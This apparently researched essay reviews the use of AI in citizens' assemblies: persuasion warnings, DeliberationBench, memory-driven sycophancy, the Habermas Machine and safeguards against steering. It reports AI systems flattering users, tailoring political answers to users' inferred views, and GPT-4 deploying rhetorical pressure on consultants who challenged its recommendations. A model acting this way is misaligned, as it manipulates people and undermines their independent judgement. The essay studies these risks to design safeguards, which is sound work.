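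The notice cut the change in opinion by 48 percent (confidence interval 37 to 60 percent), a modest reduction averaging about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Some people would have moved toward the middle anyway, and the experiments had no control group that skipped the persuasion to measure that shift, so the notice may have blocked more than half of the persuasive effect. Telling people which side the AI would argue for had no detectable further effect. Participants' general trust in AI didn't fall significantly.

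In *Just the Facts*, however, telling participants openly that the AI would try to persuade them didn't detectably weaken its effect on conspiracy beliefs, which still fell by 9 points. The two studies used different wording, and one concerned factual beliefs while the other concerned political attitudes, so either difference could explain the conflict. Orchinik and Rand caution that warnings may work differently on factual beliefs. Labelling a message as AI-generated gives readers no reason to look for what it left out, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite research that found no reduction in persuasive effect from such labels.

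The timing of a warning may also matter. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026) cites research in which people seldom noticed manipulative turns in a conversation but complied less when a warning appeared just in time. A mini-public could show its warning each time a member opens the assistant, not only on the first morning.

These figures don't show whether a warning also makes people discount sound arguments. If it makes the bus driver discount everything the AI tells her, she will move half as far in response to a slanted argument and perhaps half as far in response to a sound one. That is only partly an improvement for someone trying to reflect on her views. Orchinik and Rand say that work is still needed on making people more discerning, not just more sceptical.

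### Opposing AI advocates

Organisers could instead give members two AI advocates, one for each side. This would imitate the competing experts in a deliberative poll without requiring anyone to build a neutral assistant. There is little direct evidence on whether it works. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda on chatbots with several differing personas, says their effect on problems such as bias and manipulation is understudied.

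The closest test is Costello and colleagues' work on conspiracy theories, which found that after an AI had raised people's belief in one, a later correction reversed the increase. So people persuaded by one side can still be persuaded by the other. But those participants were returning to a better-supported belief, and they heard the two sides one after the other. On a question like assisted dying, the advocate who speaks last might have the advantage.

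Two advocates could also be unintentionally unequal. Organisers can give both the same model and word limit, and vary which one goes first, but they can't give both the same supply of facts. The case for a new power station comes with figures on cost, emissions and accidents, while the case that a community should not have to live beside one may rest on a principle with no figures. If the number of claims persuades people, the second advocate is at a disadvantage, which could decide the result on questions about values.

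## AI as the participants' source of information

Organisers can avoid mismatched advocates by giving members an ordinary AI assistant with no side to argue, either to answer questions or as a private thinking partner. But *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent, and persuasive* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can persuade people even when used as a source of information.

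### What the answer includes

If the bus driver asks whether nuclear power is safe, an assistant could compare deaths per unit of electricity across energy sources, which makes nuclear power look very safe. It could also begin with the evacuations around Chernobyl and Fukushima. Both answers can be accurate, but she can't easily see what hers left out. She also may not check other sources. Brookings cites research showing that people click fewer links when a search gives them an AI summary.

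Models differ in how much of the opposing case they include. Digital Trends reports that when the Washington Post put political questions to several models, OpenAI's model gave one-sided, left-leaning answers 80 percent of the time, while Google's Gemini gave arguments from both sides in more than 90 percent of its answers. The test used short answers and didn't measure whether they changed anyone's mind.

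People may also be less wary of an assistant than of a person. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes research by Tormala and Lu, who found that people are more receptive to an opposing message when they hear that an AI wrote it. People consider AI better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them. That could help the teacher listen to an argument he would dismiss from a campaigner, but it would also make him more receptive to a slanted answer.

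### Comparing chatbots with deliberative polls

*DeliberationBench* measured the direction in which ordinary chatbots shift people's views. In the experiment, 4,088 Americans rated policy proposals from 0 to 10, talked with one of six AI models, and rated the proposals again. The 65 proposals, on subjects including taxes, energy, voting rules and how chatbots should behave, came from four deliberative polls that Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran between 2019 and 2023. This let the researchers compare the shift on each proposal with the shift in the polls.

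The models' only instruction was not to reveal their name or maker. Participants could start with a ready-made message asking the chatbot to be their discussion partner. Conversations about policy lasted ten minutes on average. A randomly chosen quarter of participants, the control group, talked about travel instead.

Individual ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on the questions about US politics and 1.30 points on those about AI, though some of that movement is ordinary noise from answering twice. More importantly, proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the chatbot conversations, both for US politics (p = 0.02, meaning that chance alone would produce a link this strong about one time in 50) and for AI (p = 0.01). The control group showed no such link, so merely chatting with an AI doesn't explain it.

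The effect on disagreement was different:

| Change on the 0 to 10 scale | Deliberative polls | Chatbot conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spread of opinion (standard deviation) | −0.13 | +0.11 (US politics), +0.10 (AI) |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | −0.31 | +0.03 |

The increase in spread is uncertain because it didn't differ significantly from the change in the control group (p = 0.07). The +0.03 change in the party gap is indistinguishable from zero, and the researchers hadn't planned that comparison. Still, the chatbots clearly didn't bring the parties together as the polls had.

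A poll and a chatbot can shift average opinion by the same amount but have opposite effects on disagreement. Suppose supporters of a proposal start at 7 and an equal number of opponents start at 3. They might finish at 6.5 and 4.5 after the poll, or at 8 and 3 after talking to the chatbot. The average rises from 5 to 5.5 both times, but the gap between the groups, initially 4 points, shrinks to 2 in the poll and grows to 5 with the chatbot.

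*DeliberationBench* suggests that the models may have told users what they wanted to hear, though its data don't confirm this. A simpler possibility is that no other people took part in the conversation. If the bus driver talks only with a program, she can't be surprised to find that an opponent is decent and sensible.

### What the benchmark can and can't show

In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt base their benchmark on the assumption that opinions in deliberative polls change mainly because of good influences, such as new information and reflection. If so, a chatbot that moves people in the opposite direction from the polls deserves investigation. They accept that a chatbot that moves people in the same direction may be using faulty arguments or incomplete information.

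The assumption is weakest for the questions about AI. Six of the benchmark's twelve topics come from Meta's 2023 forum on generative AI, and Meta had a commercial interest in the answers. Several questions asked whether chatbots should use past conversations to offer the "best user experience", which makes personalisation sound attractive before anyone has discussed it. If a briefing and a chatbot were both slanted towards personalisation, their effects would match without either being fair. The researchers acknowledge that even a careful poll depends on experts choosing what goes into the briefing.

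The polls are also an imperfect measure of what informed people would think. A different random sample of people might have changed their opinions differently. The facts also change, which is why *DeliberationBench* left out immigration and some other issues. A model that gave people better information than the poll did could score worse as a result.

Kroner Dale and colleagues warn AI companies not to train models toward a perfect correlation, because a model trained to reproduce poll results might learn to push people toward known answers by whatever method worked. They instead treat a correlation of zero or below as a warning sign, to use alongside tests of accuracy and fair representation of different viewpoints.

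Another limit is that the benchmark needs a deliberative poll on the same question, and organisers usually convene a mini-public because nobody has held such a poll. They can use the benchmark to screen out models that perform badly on older questions, but not to certify a model's answers on assisted dying.

### Why six models aren't six independent opinions

The six models in the experiment came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and DeepSeek, but influenced people in much the same way. The researchers found no significant difference between models on 11 of the 12 topics, and the difference on the twelfth was not significant after correcting for multiple tests. The experiment could have missed moderate differences because only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model. But *DeliberationBench* also cites earlier work showing that political biases are highly correlated across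 models.

Correlated biases limit what organisers gain by using several models. If each of n models has a slant with standard deviation s, and any two slants have correlation r, then:

standard deviation of the average slant = s × √((1 + (n − 1) × r) / n)

If s is 2 points, the average slant of six independent models would have a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. If r is 0.8, the standard deviation would be about 1.8 points, hardly better than using one model.

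Models sometimes disagree sharply. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) relays a TechCrunch report on a test that forced two models to name a candidate in nearly 500 American midterm races. Grok chose the Republican in 92 percent of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT chose the Democrat in 97 percent. OpenAI objected that the test used a developer interface and didn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. Forcing a model to pick a candidate also differs from discussing a tax with it for ten minutes, and these were newer models. The two findings are compatible, but organisers can't assume either that models will agree or that they will answer independently. Organisers should put their own questions to several models beforehand and show members where the answers differ, which is more useful than averaging them.

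Members' opinions of a model won't help organisers choose one. Study participants rated DeepSeek's model as accurate, compelling and enjoyable and rated GPT-5 significantly lower on most of these qualities, but the two models had similar effects on people's views.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites a finding by Rathje and colleagues that sycophantic AI makes people's attitudes more extreme and increases overconfidence. A private thinking partner that behaved this way could leave the teacher more confident in his opinion without giving him a new reason for it.

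A model is more likely to agree with someone when it has more information about them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) tested 14 models and found that a one-paragraph profile of the user, placed just before a question, raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. A profile of a different kind of person made little difference. The effect weakened when a lot of other text separated the profile from the question.

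Commercial chatbots often create such profiles with a memory feature that condenses past conversations. The profiles seem to do more harm than the conversations alone. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), memory profiles increased agreement by 33 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 45 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 2 and 12 percent for users' past conversations. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either, so the problem isn't inevitable. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) traces much of the increase to the step that extracts memories from a conversation. That step might turn an hour of the teacher's doubts into a note that he opposes assisted dying, though the paper's tests used questions with correct answers.

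Deleting a chatbot's memory doesn't remove every clue to a user's politics. In *AI Pandering* (2026), AI-driven test users took on political personas without stating their ideology, and ChatGPT and Grok still adapted what they told these users about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The chatbots in the *DeliberationBench* experiment could have picked up similar clues from what participants wrote.

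### ChatGPT with its memory on and off

A Princeton team tested ChatGPT's memory feature in real accounts just before the 2026 midterm elections for *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026). The team had 160 users in five states install a browser extension that asked each election question from their own accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI models that weren't told which answers used memory then rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans).

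The repeats matter because ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice. If two answers without memory typically differ by 0.5 points, and an answer with memory differs from one without by 0.6, only the extra 0.1 comes from memory. The actual extra difference was 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points. With memory on, answers moved toward the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations on average.

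The judges found that ChatGPT outright recommended how to vote in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. The slant seems to have come from what the answers emphasised, since sources and tone hardly differed. For example, when a Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy asked about the Michigan Senate race, the answer scored 0 without memory and −3 with it. ChatGPT's answers vary even without a change in memory, though, so this one pair is weak evidence.

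A tenth of a point is a very small effect, the results are preliminary, and the audit didn't measure whether any user's opinion changed. The direction of the effect is still a concern for a mini-public. If the AI's answers lean left for Democrats and right for Republicans, the slants can cancel out in the group's average while members arrive with different understandings of the same issue.

### Do people learn as much as from a web search?

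Despite these risks, chatbots do help people learn. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, estimate that 13 percent of eligible British voters used a chatbot for information relevant to their choice in the week before the 2024 election. In a randomised trial, 1,147 people researched subjects such as immigration and climate change with either a chatbot or a search engine. Belief in true statements rose relative to belief in false ones by almost exactly the same amount in both groups. The chatbot users took about 18 minutes and the search engine users about 20.

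A second trial, with 1,711 people, instructed GPT-4o to support users' existing beliefs or to argue for a randomly chosen view. Neither instruction detectably changed what people believed. This conflicts with Rathje and colleagues' finding on sycophancy and with the large effects found for AI instructed to persuade. One possible reason is that participants were looking up facts, which gives a model less room to flatter them or argue than discussing their opinions does. The sessions were also short and the models are now old.

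Doing research also moved people's political opinions toward more progressive positions, by similar amounts whether they used a chatbot or a search engine. Without the search-engine group, an organiser might have blamed the chatbot for the shift.

Taylor and Richey's *AI chatbots and political learning* also found little difference between ChatGPT and Google in two experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety, although ChatGPT users better understood what they had read. Jaidka and Furniturewala's *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps* reports that chatbots can widen the gap in political knowledge between men and women.

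A quiz measures what members learned better than asking them how much they learned. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), a study of a voting-advice chatbot, the odds of reporting a higher knowledge gain were more than twice as high for people who used chatbots daily as for people who rarely or never did. The daily users may have used the voting-advice chatbot more skilfully, or just liked it more.

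### When users challenge the answer

A member who suspects a mistake will naturally ask the assistant about it. Researchers observed this at Boston Consulting Group, where consultants used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. Stackpole's *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (2026) reports that 244 consultants took part. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* focuses on 72 who tried to check the model's answers.

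When these consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 first added statistics that supported it. If they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept its conclusion. When challenged further, it used a wider mixture of arguments, claims to credibility and attempts at rapport. A model can therefore be sycophantic, telling a user that she is right, while still repeating the recommendation she objected to.

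Downes criticises the study for using a 2023 model and a task that may have no correct answer. A student might also defend a business plan against a professor, so standing firm isn't always a fault. These are good reasons not to assume that current assistants respond the same way. But the practical advice in Walsh's article, to check doubtful answers outside the chat, doesn't depend on how common the behaviour is. Participants could use the briefing booklet for this. The researchers also suggest using a second AI system to criticise the first, though this would help less if both had the same bias.

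### Rules for AI briefings

Restricting the assistant to fixed sources has the best experimental support. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher tested a chatbot based on California's official voter guide, which includes arguments for and against each ballot measure. For each question, the program gave the model material from the guide to answer from. They randomly assigned 1,463 people to use either the chatbot or the guide itself.

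Chatbot users answered in-depth questions 18 percent more accurately and 10 percent faster. They were about half as likely to be highly confident in a wrong answer. The chatbot had no clear effect on which way people voted, though the estimate was imprecise. A week later, the two groups scored the same on a quiz taken without either tool.

The trial shows that an assistant with fixed sources can help people use a briefing. It doesn't show that fixed sources prevent steering, because no group used an unrestricted chatbot. Even with a balanced guide, the model selects which passages to emphasise. But critics can compare its answer with a published text, which they can't do when it draws on everything in its training data. Organisers should have each answer link to the passages it used.

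Switching memory off takes almost no effort, and the Princeton audit directly supports doing so, although the benefit it found was small. ChatGPT can often still see a user's full name and approximate location with memory off, so it would be safer for organisers to provide new, anonymous accounts than to ask members to change the settings themselves.

There is less direct evidence for sharing answers. In the hiring experiment, members who shared one assistant were no less accurate than those who each had their own, but the experiment didn't test for slant. The reason to share answers is that AI answers can be inconsistent. States United's *AI and Elections* found that ChatGPT and Google AI gave incomplete and inconsistent answers to common voter questions in 2026, even as accuracy improved. If the bus driver and her neighbour ask the same question and get different answers, neither will know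 unless they compare them. A public log would let the whole assembly and the witnesses spot the difference.

The teacher might not want his doubts about the sanctity of life in a public log. Organisers could make factual answers public and keep reflection private. The private assistant would ask questions but supply no new facts. It could still steer him through its choice of questions, so outsiders should be able to inspect its instructions and test it with invented users who hold different views.

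Opposing briefs are promising but largely untested. Organisers could have a model draft the best case for each side from the same sources, let supporters and opponents correct the drafts, and give every participant both briefs. Unlike live advocates, the briefs wouldn't adapt to the reader. But if the evidence on a factual question strongly favoured one side, briefs of equal length could mislead participants by suggesting that it was balanced.

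Research on journaling apps gives some support for forming a view before consulting the assistant. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reflective Agency* that reflection should start with the user, and that software should leave room for more than one interpretation of what someone writes. They cite a study in which suggestions preserved people's sense of authorship better when they came after writing rather than during it. A sense of authorship doesn't prove independence, though, and writing down an opinion could make the teacher more reluctant to change it. He could write down his reasons and uncertainties instead.

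Participants should also withhold their notes on their own views from the assistant at first, since a model is more likely to agree with a view it has been given. A researcher on an MIT study of election answers made a related suggestion to Fortune (2025), which was to start with a fairly generic answer and let the conversation add depth. In a mini-public, every member could receive the same first answer to a common question, though later answers would still adapt to what each person wrote. To test whether writing before consulting the assistant helps, organisers could randomly assign half the members to write first and half to consult the assistant first, then compare their confidential answers and how well they can state the case against their own view.

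## AI as mediator and author of group statements

Once members have formed their views, an assembly has to turn them into a text. Whoever writes it gains influence over what the group appears to think. An AI mediator can produce a draft in seconds. The best-studied one is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people who reason together under ideal conditions will come to agree.

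### How the Habermas Machine works

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe a procedure for small groups, typically of five people:

1. Members spend five minutes privately writing their opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and their reasons for it.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements on the group's behalf.
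3. A second, smaller model predicts how each member would rank the candidates, using what that member wrote.
4. The program treats the predicted rankings as votes and counts them with the Schulze method, which compares candidates two at a time. A candidate that beats every other one in these contests wins.
5. The program repeats this process to produce several winners, and the members rank those themselves.
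6. Members privately criticise the statement that came top. The system uses their critiques to write new candidates and runs the same selection again.
7. Members choose between the original statement and the revised one.

A round takes about 15 minutes, and the members never speak to each other. The researchers trained both models on ratings and rankings from earlier groups. They also tested the system with parts removed and found that the simulated election had the largest effect on how strongly members endorsed the result.

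### What the 2024 experiments found

The study involved 5,734 people in the UK in 2023, so the AI models it used are now old. In one experiment with 75 groups, the researchers picked a random member of each group as mediator, gave them some training, and offered a bonus for statements the group preferred. Members preferred the AI's statement 56 percent of the time and the human's 44 percent. Neither mediator received critiques. The AI's statements were longer (126 words on average, against 105), but members still agreed with them more strongly after the researchers accounted for length. The AI's lead over these beginners was modest, and a professional mediator might have done better.

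Critiques improved the statements. Across three further sets of groups, members preferred the revised version to the original 64 to 68 percent of the time. They might have done so only because they had put more work into the revised version. To test this, the researchers ran another experiment in which some revised statements did not incorporate the critiques, and members ranked those lower.

Groups also became less divided. The gap between the shares on each side of a question grew by about 8 points on average, equivalent to a change from a 60–40 split to 64–36. In one set, the share of groups that were unanimous rose from 23 to 39 percent. Agreement didn't change among 372 people who only read and rated one another's opinions, but it seemed to rise when a human mediator's statement won, so the mediation process may matter more than having an AI run it.

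To see whose views the statements reflected, Tessler and colleagues used software to place each text on a line from disagreement to agreement. People in the minority made up 29 percent of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, equal to their share of the group, and 0.36 in the revised statements. If the majority's opinions sit at +1 on the line and the minority's at −1, the revision moves the statement from 0.42 to 0.28. The minority's weight probably rose because the first draft appeals mostly to the majority, so the minority has more to criticise.

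Giving the minority extra weight could be a fair response to its objections, but the members themselves moved more often toward the majority. The measure also records only which way a text leans, and a statement can lean toward the minority without giving the minority's reasons. Outside judges saw no difference between the AI's statements and the human mediators' statements in how well they included the minority view.

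Two hundred people chosen to represent the UK population used the Habermas Machine in three weekly one-hour sessions, without expert witnesses. The share who thought the country should try to reduce its prison population rose from 60 to 75 percent, and support for easier entry for asylum seekers rose from 39 to 51 percent. Views on Brexit didn't change. The researchers found no significant link between the side the AI's statements favoured and the direction in which people moved. But a statement can take a middle position and still present one side's reasons more attractively, so this finding doesn't rule out that the AI swayed people. Because all the groups used the Habermas Machine, we also can't tell how much opinions would have moved without it.

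### A fair count of an unfair list

Suppose the retired teacher and four others use such a system to write a statement on assisted dying. The group might adopt one of three positions: legalise it for anyone with an incurable illness (A), legalise it only for people expected to die within six months (B), or keep the ban (C).

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
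| Two members | A | B | C |
| Two members | C | B | A |
| The teacher | B | A | C |

B beats A by 3 votes to 2, because the teacher and the two supporters of the ban prefer B. B also beats C by 3 to 2, so B should win. But if the language model never proposes B, A wins by beating C 3 to 2. A also wins if B is on the list but the second model wrongly predicts that the teacher prefers A to B, because A then beats both B and C by 3 to 2.

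Even though the program counts correctly every time, a fair count can't repair a biased list or biased predictions. Someone who wanted A to win could bias either one without tampering with the count, and either could also be biased by accident. As Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, the Habermas Machine had no special mechanism for producing a varied list. It only avoided proposing exactly the same statement twice. The Schulze method stops near-copies from splitting the vote, but it can't add a position that is missing from the list.

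Members have some chance to correct these errors. They rank several winning statements themselves, and the teacher could ask for a six-month limit in his critique. But someone new to the subject may not think to ask for that.

Prediction errors may also affect some people more than others. Tessler and colleagues (2026) warn that a model may misread people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words. The group's statement would then drift toward the views of its most articulate members, as can happen in a spoken discussion.

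### Misstating a view to gain influence

The Habermas Machine relies on members writing what they really think. It uses only the order of their preferences, so nobody gains extra weight by claiming to feel more strongly than the others. But members can still misrepresent that order.

Suppose the two supporters of A write that a six-month limit would be cruel and that they would rather keep the ban. The system then predicts that they rank B last. B still beats A by 3 to 2, and A beats C by 3 to 2, but C now beats B by 4 to 1, so no statement beats both of the others. The Schulze method resolves such cycles by comparing the strength of the majorities linking the statements, which here rules out B and leaves A and C tied. If the two members had been honest, B, their second choice, would have won. By lying, they gain a chance of getting A, their first choice, but risk getting C, their last.

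Members could also use their critiques to manipulate the group statement. If revised statements give dissenters more than their proportional weight, a member who mostly agrees with a draft might gain by pretending to oppose it. Tessler and colleagues think people could learn such tricks by using the system repeatedly, and they call for tests of how well it resists them. Members of a one-off assembly would get little practice, but an interest group could rehearse on a similar system and coach any sympathisers who win a seat.

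### When people agree only on the wording

A group may accept a text because its members read it differently. The statement "Assisted dying should be available with strong safeguards" could satisfy both a member who wants two doctors to sign a form and one who would turn down nearly every patient. A system that searches for the most widely endorsed statement might produce many sentences like this.

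Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, tested whether vague statements really do attract more support. They measure ambiguity by asking a varied set of readers whether a text permits or prohibits each of a list of concrete cases. If x is the average judgement that it permits a case, then:

disagreement about the case = 4 × x × (1 − x)

The result is 0 if all the readers agree and 1 if they split evenly. If x is 0.9, the result is 0.36. A text's ambiguity is the average result over all the cases.

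The researchers applied the measure to the Habermas Machine's statements, using language models to play the readers. The more ambiguous statements got fewer "strongly agree" ratings and more "slightly agree" and neutral ones, while the number of people who disagreed hardly changed. The analysis can't show that ambiguity caused the weaker support. The simulated readers are also a rough substitute for people, since their scores correlated at only 0.48 with those of human readers in a test on 20 campus speech policies.

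If the result is right, a system designed to produce strong agreement gains little from vague statements. But a vague statement can still pass, because a member who slightly agrees will probably vote for it. The risk may grow with group size. In 2026, Tessler and colleagues warned that seeking endorsement from very large groups could produce short, bland texts.

### What members lose by not talking

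People who write privately to a mediator don't have to worry about visible disapproval from other participants. In surveys after the 2024 experiments, participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view. But they also got no practice listening to or answering someone who disagreed with them. Tessler and colleagues accept that the procedure does little to build trust and empathy, and say it is unclear whether people will stand by an agreement reached without that trust and empathy. *Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM response to the 2024 study, argues that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation.

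Some critics object to the goal of agreement itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by Volpe that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason with one another, and that Habermas never said deliberation should aim at consensus. A mediator can write that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, and members may endorse that as a fair record. But when a process selects a single statement by popularity, nothing guarantees that the statement will include dissenters' views.

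A machine-written statement may also replace the reasons of someone reflecting on his values with more fluent ones, without his noticing. In two-thirds of the rounds in the 2024 experiments, participants said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did, yet in 60 percent of rounds they said their view hadn't changed. The statement may have put into words what they already thought, but people who are poor at noticing changes in their opinions would find it hard to tell whether it had done that or replaced their reasons.

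### Mapping opinions and practising agreement

Polis, an online platform for large consultations, can show participants where they agree without writing a conclusion for them. Participants submit short statements and vote on each other's. The software then groups people who vote alike and shows which statements each group supports. Taiwan used Polis in a process called vTaiwan to discuss regulating ride-hailing apps, and the discussion contributed to later legislation. Austria used it alongside its national citizens' assembly on climate.

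Dong and colleagues score each Polis statement by its support in whichever group likes it less. A statement with 95 percent support in one group and 20 percent in the other scores 20, while one with 75 and 70 percent scores 70. In four Polis consultations, they found no significant link between a statement's score and its ambiguity, so vague statements didn't appeal more widely there either.

Anyone in a Polis consultation can propose an idea, such as a six-month limit, and people vote on it directly, so the system doesn't need to predict their rankings. But the votes show little about people's reasons, and someone still has to turn the map of opinions into a recommendation. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) considers it safer for AI to find agreement among positions people have written, as Polis does, than to generate a consensus statement,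 which risks replacing their deliberation.

*Agora* (Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) instead trains people to find agreement themselves. Users draft a policy, and a language model predicts how much each of 90 previously interviewed people would support it. Users can listen to clips of the interviewees explaining their experiences, then revise the draft and see how the predictions change.

In an experiment with 44 students, some used the full version while a control group saw only the predicted levels of support. Those who could hear the interviews reported understanding other people's perspectives better (5.6 against 4.7 on average), and their policies acknowledged opposing views more often. Both groups ended with predicted support of roughly 70 to 75 percent. One student in the control group described adding words that "kind of mask the meaning of the statement". This illustrates how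 people who see only a score may start writing to raise it, though the student may not have been typical, because the two groups' drafts were about equally specific.

The study was small and measured what students reported right after the task, so it doesn't show that they became better at reaching agreement with real opponents. Agora's predictions matched the interviewees' stated positions 82 percent of the time. A system with that accuracy and independent errors would predict all five members of a group correctly only 37 percent of the time. The Habermas Machine uses a different model and works from members' own words on the exact question, so its accuracy could be higher or lower.

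### Systems in public use

The Habermas Machine experiments did not affect any real decisions. A related system is now open to the public. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a website where each user has an AI agent that interviews them, writes opinions for them, proposes group statements and ranks the other agents' proposals. By May 2026, the site had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents. An agent can join a discussion without its user being present or knowing about it.

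The agents tended to sound alike. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Opinions were more varied when the agent had first interviewed its user about the specific topic, although only 33 opinions came from such interviews.

Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a group statement and report a trade-off between representing everyone and giving policymakers something they can act on. Two AI judges compared each statement with a standard AI summary. The site's own method, in which the agents' rankings decide, represented users better than the summary in 62 percent of one judge's verdicts and 93 percent of the other's. Telling a single model to be specific produced a much more usable statement. For representing users, its figures were 26 and 87 percent, so the size of the trade-off depends heavily on the judge.

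Other research gives reasons for caution about letting AI agents stand in for people. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) used survey records to build AI versions of a real panel's members. Before the discussion, 57 percent of the real panel wanted a halted construction project to resume, compared with 29 to 89 percent of the AI versions, depending on the model. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) reports that models in a group agree with one another more than members of the human groups they imitate do.

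Practitioners have used AI more cautiously elsewhere. Dong and colleagues cite a 2025 project in which Konya and colleagues used AI and online dialogues to look for common ground between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. *Understanding what citizens think about Antimicrobial Resistance* covers deliberative polls in six middle-income countries. Stanford's automated moderator ran the small groups in these polls, and the results came from surveys.

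### How close should AI come to the decision?

Supporters of AI mediation argue that an assembly gives perhaps a hundred people a serious hearing and leaves everyone else out. Enríquez and colleagues point out that once an AI system exists, adding each participant costs little, and that AI translation and plain-language help can bring in people whom ordinary meetings exclude. However, they adopt the position of Lazar and Manuali, who would keep language models away from formal democratic decisions but use them to improve public discussion.

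Tessler and colleagues also speculate that AI mediators could help parties negotiate the wording of legislation or help countries agree on international rules. The AI's text would remain a proposal for people to revise, approve or reject.

Sceptics doubt that scale should be the aim. In *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, Moats and Ganguly (2025) reviewed ten projects that OpenAI funded in 2023 to design ways for the public to shape AI. They found that the projects shared several largely unspoken assumptions, and encourage other forms of participation, perhaps from outside the technology industry. Ahn and colleagues, in a chapter summarised in Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues' *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), accept a role for AI but insist that judgement, disagreement and shared decisions must remain human.

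Scale is a weak reason to use AI in a single assembly. Opinions in the 2024 study averaged 65 words, so 40 members would write about 2,600 words, which each of them could read in 15 minutes. AI becomes useful with thousands of participants, but then nobody can easily check whether its statement reflects what the participants wrote or includes opinions none of them expressed.

Tessler and colleagues propose dividing the task into stages so that participants can check the text at every level. A thousand residents would form 100 tables of ten, and the system would write a statement for each table, then for each cluster of ten tables, and then for all ten clusters together. But if each stage kept only the majority's view, six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters, or 216 of the 1,000, could decide the outcome. Random seating and proportional weight for minorities each make such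 an extreme result very unlikely, but the possibility is a reason not to let organisers choose who sits where.

Public discussion and formal decisions are also hard to keep separate. An AI system that drafted recommendations for the assemblies in eastern Belgium would have no vote, but it would influence what the parliament there had to respond to.

### Checks on AI-written statements

The simplest check is to let members approve or reject the text. This stops a statement that most of them dislike, but it can't show whether they would have preferred one they weren't offered. If the ban on assisted dying is the current law, a yes-or-no vote on A passes by 3 to 2, and nobody learns that B would have beaten it.

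Members need the right to put their own texts on the ballot. Organisers could also ask a person to draft at least one rival statement without seeing the AI's version. The 2024 results suggest this is worth the effort, since members preferred the statement by a briefly trained human 44 percent of the time. Organisers shouldn't reveal who wrote which text until the vote is over, or people may vote for or against a text because an AI wrote it.

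Publishing all the candidates, including those that lost the simulated election, would let outsiders look for positions that the system left out. Predicted rankings need more care because they reveal what individual members think. Each member could see and correct their own, as Tessler and colleagues suggest. Organisers should schedule this step, because people rarely use such a feature unprompted. Only 8 of 91 Habermolt users with an agent hosted by the site had ever revised an opinion the agent submitted for them. In a small assembly, members could rank a shortlist themselves, so the system would need predictions only to draw it up.

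To catch false agreement, members could apply the draft to a few cases before they vote. The teacher's group might consider a patient with a year to live, or one with early dementia. If members who support the same sentence give opposite answers, they can rewrite the sentence or record the disagreement.

Members who still object should be able to publish a minority report in their own words, as some members in Snohomish County did with their appendix of environmental proposals. The AI shouldn't summarise their case, since its summaries may favour the majority. Enríquez and colleagues cite research showing that AI summaries can also change with the order of the contributions. Organisers can test for this by shuffling the contributions, running the system again and comparing the statements.

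## Combining safeguards into one design

One safeguard can undermine another. If organisers publish an AI assistant's answers while a mini-public is still meeting, for example, members of groups working without AI can read them. A full design therefore has to specify the order of the steps as well as the steps themselves.

Suppose a government asks 400 people, including the retired teacher, to consider assisted dying. They form 40 groups of ten and meet on four days: a weekend, a Saturday two weeks later, and another Saturday a month after that. The main question takes some facts as given, so that answers depend more on values: "Suppose doctors could always tell when a patient had less than six months to live, and no patient came under pressure from relatives. Should the law let such a patient have help to die?" Members answer on a scale from 0 (definitely not) to 10 (definitely).

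In the table below, "tested in mini-publics" means organisers have used the safeguard in real events and researchers have measured some of the results, though seldom the effect of that safeguard alone. "Tested elsewhere" means the evidence comes from other experiments, and "argued for" means the case rests on reasoning from related findings.

| Step | Safeguard | Threat | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
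| Preparation | A board whose members want different outcomes approves the question, the briefing and the rules for reopening the result | Loaded question, one-sided evidence | Argued for |
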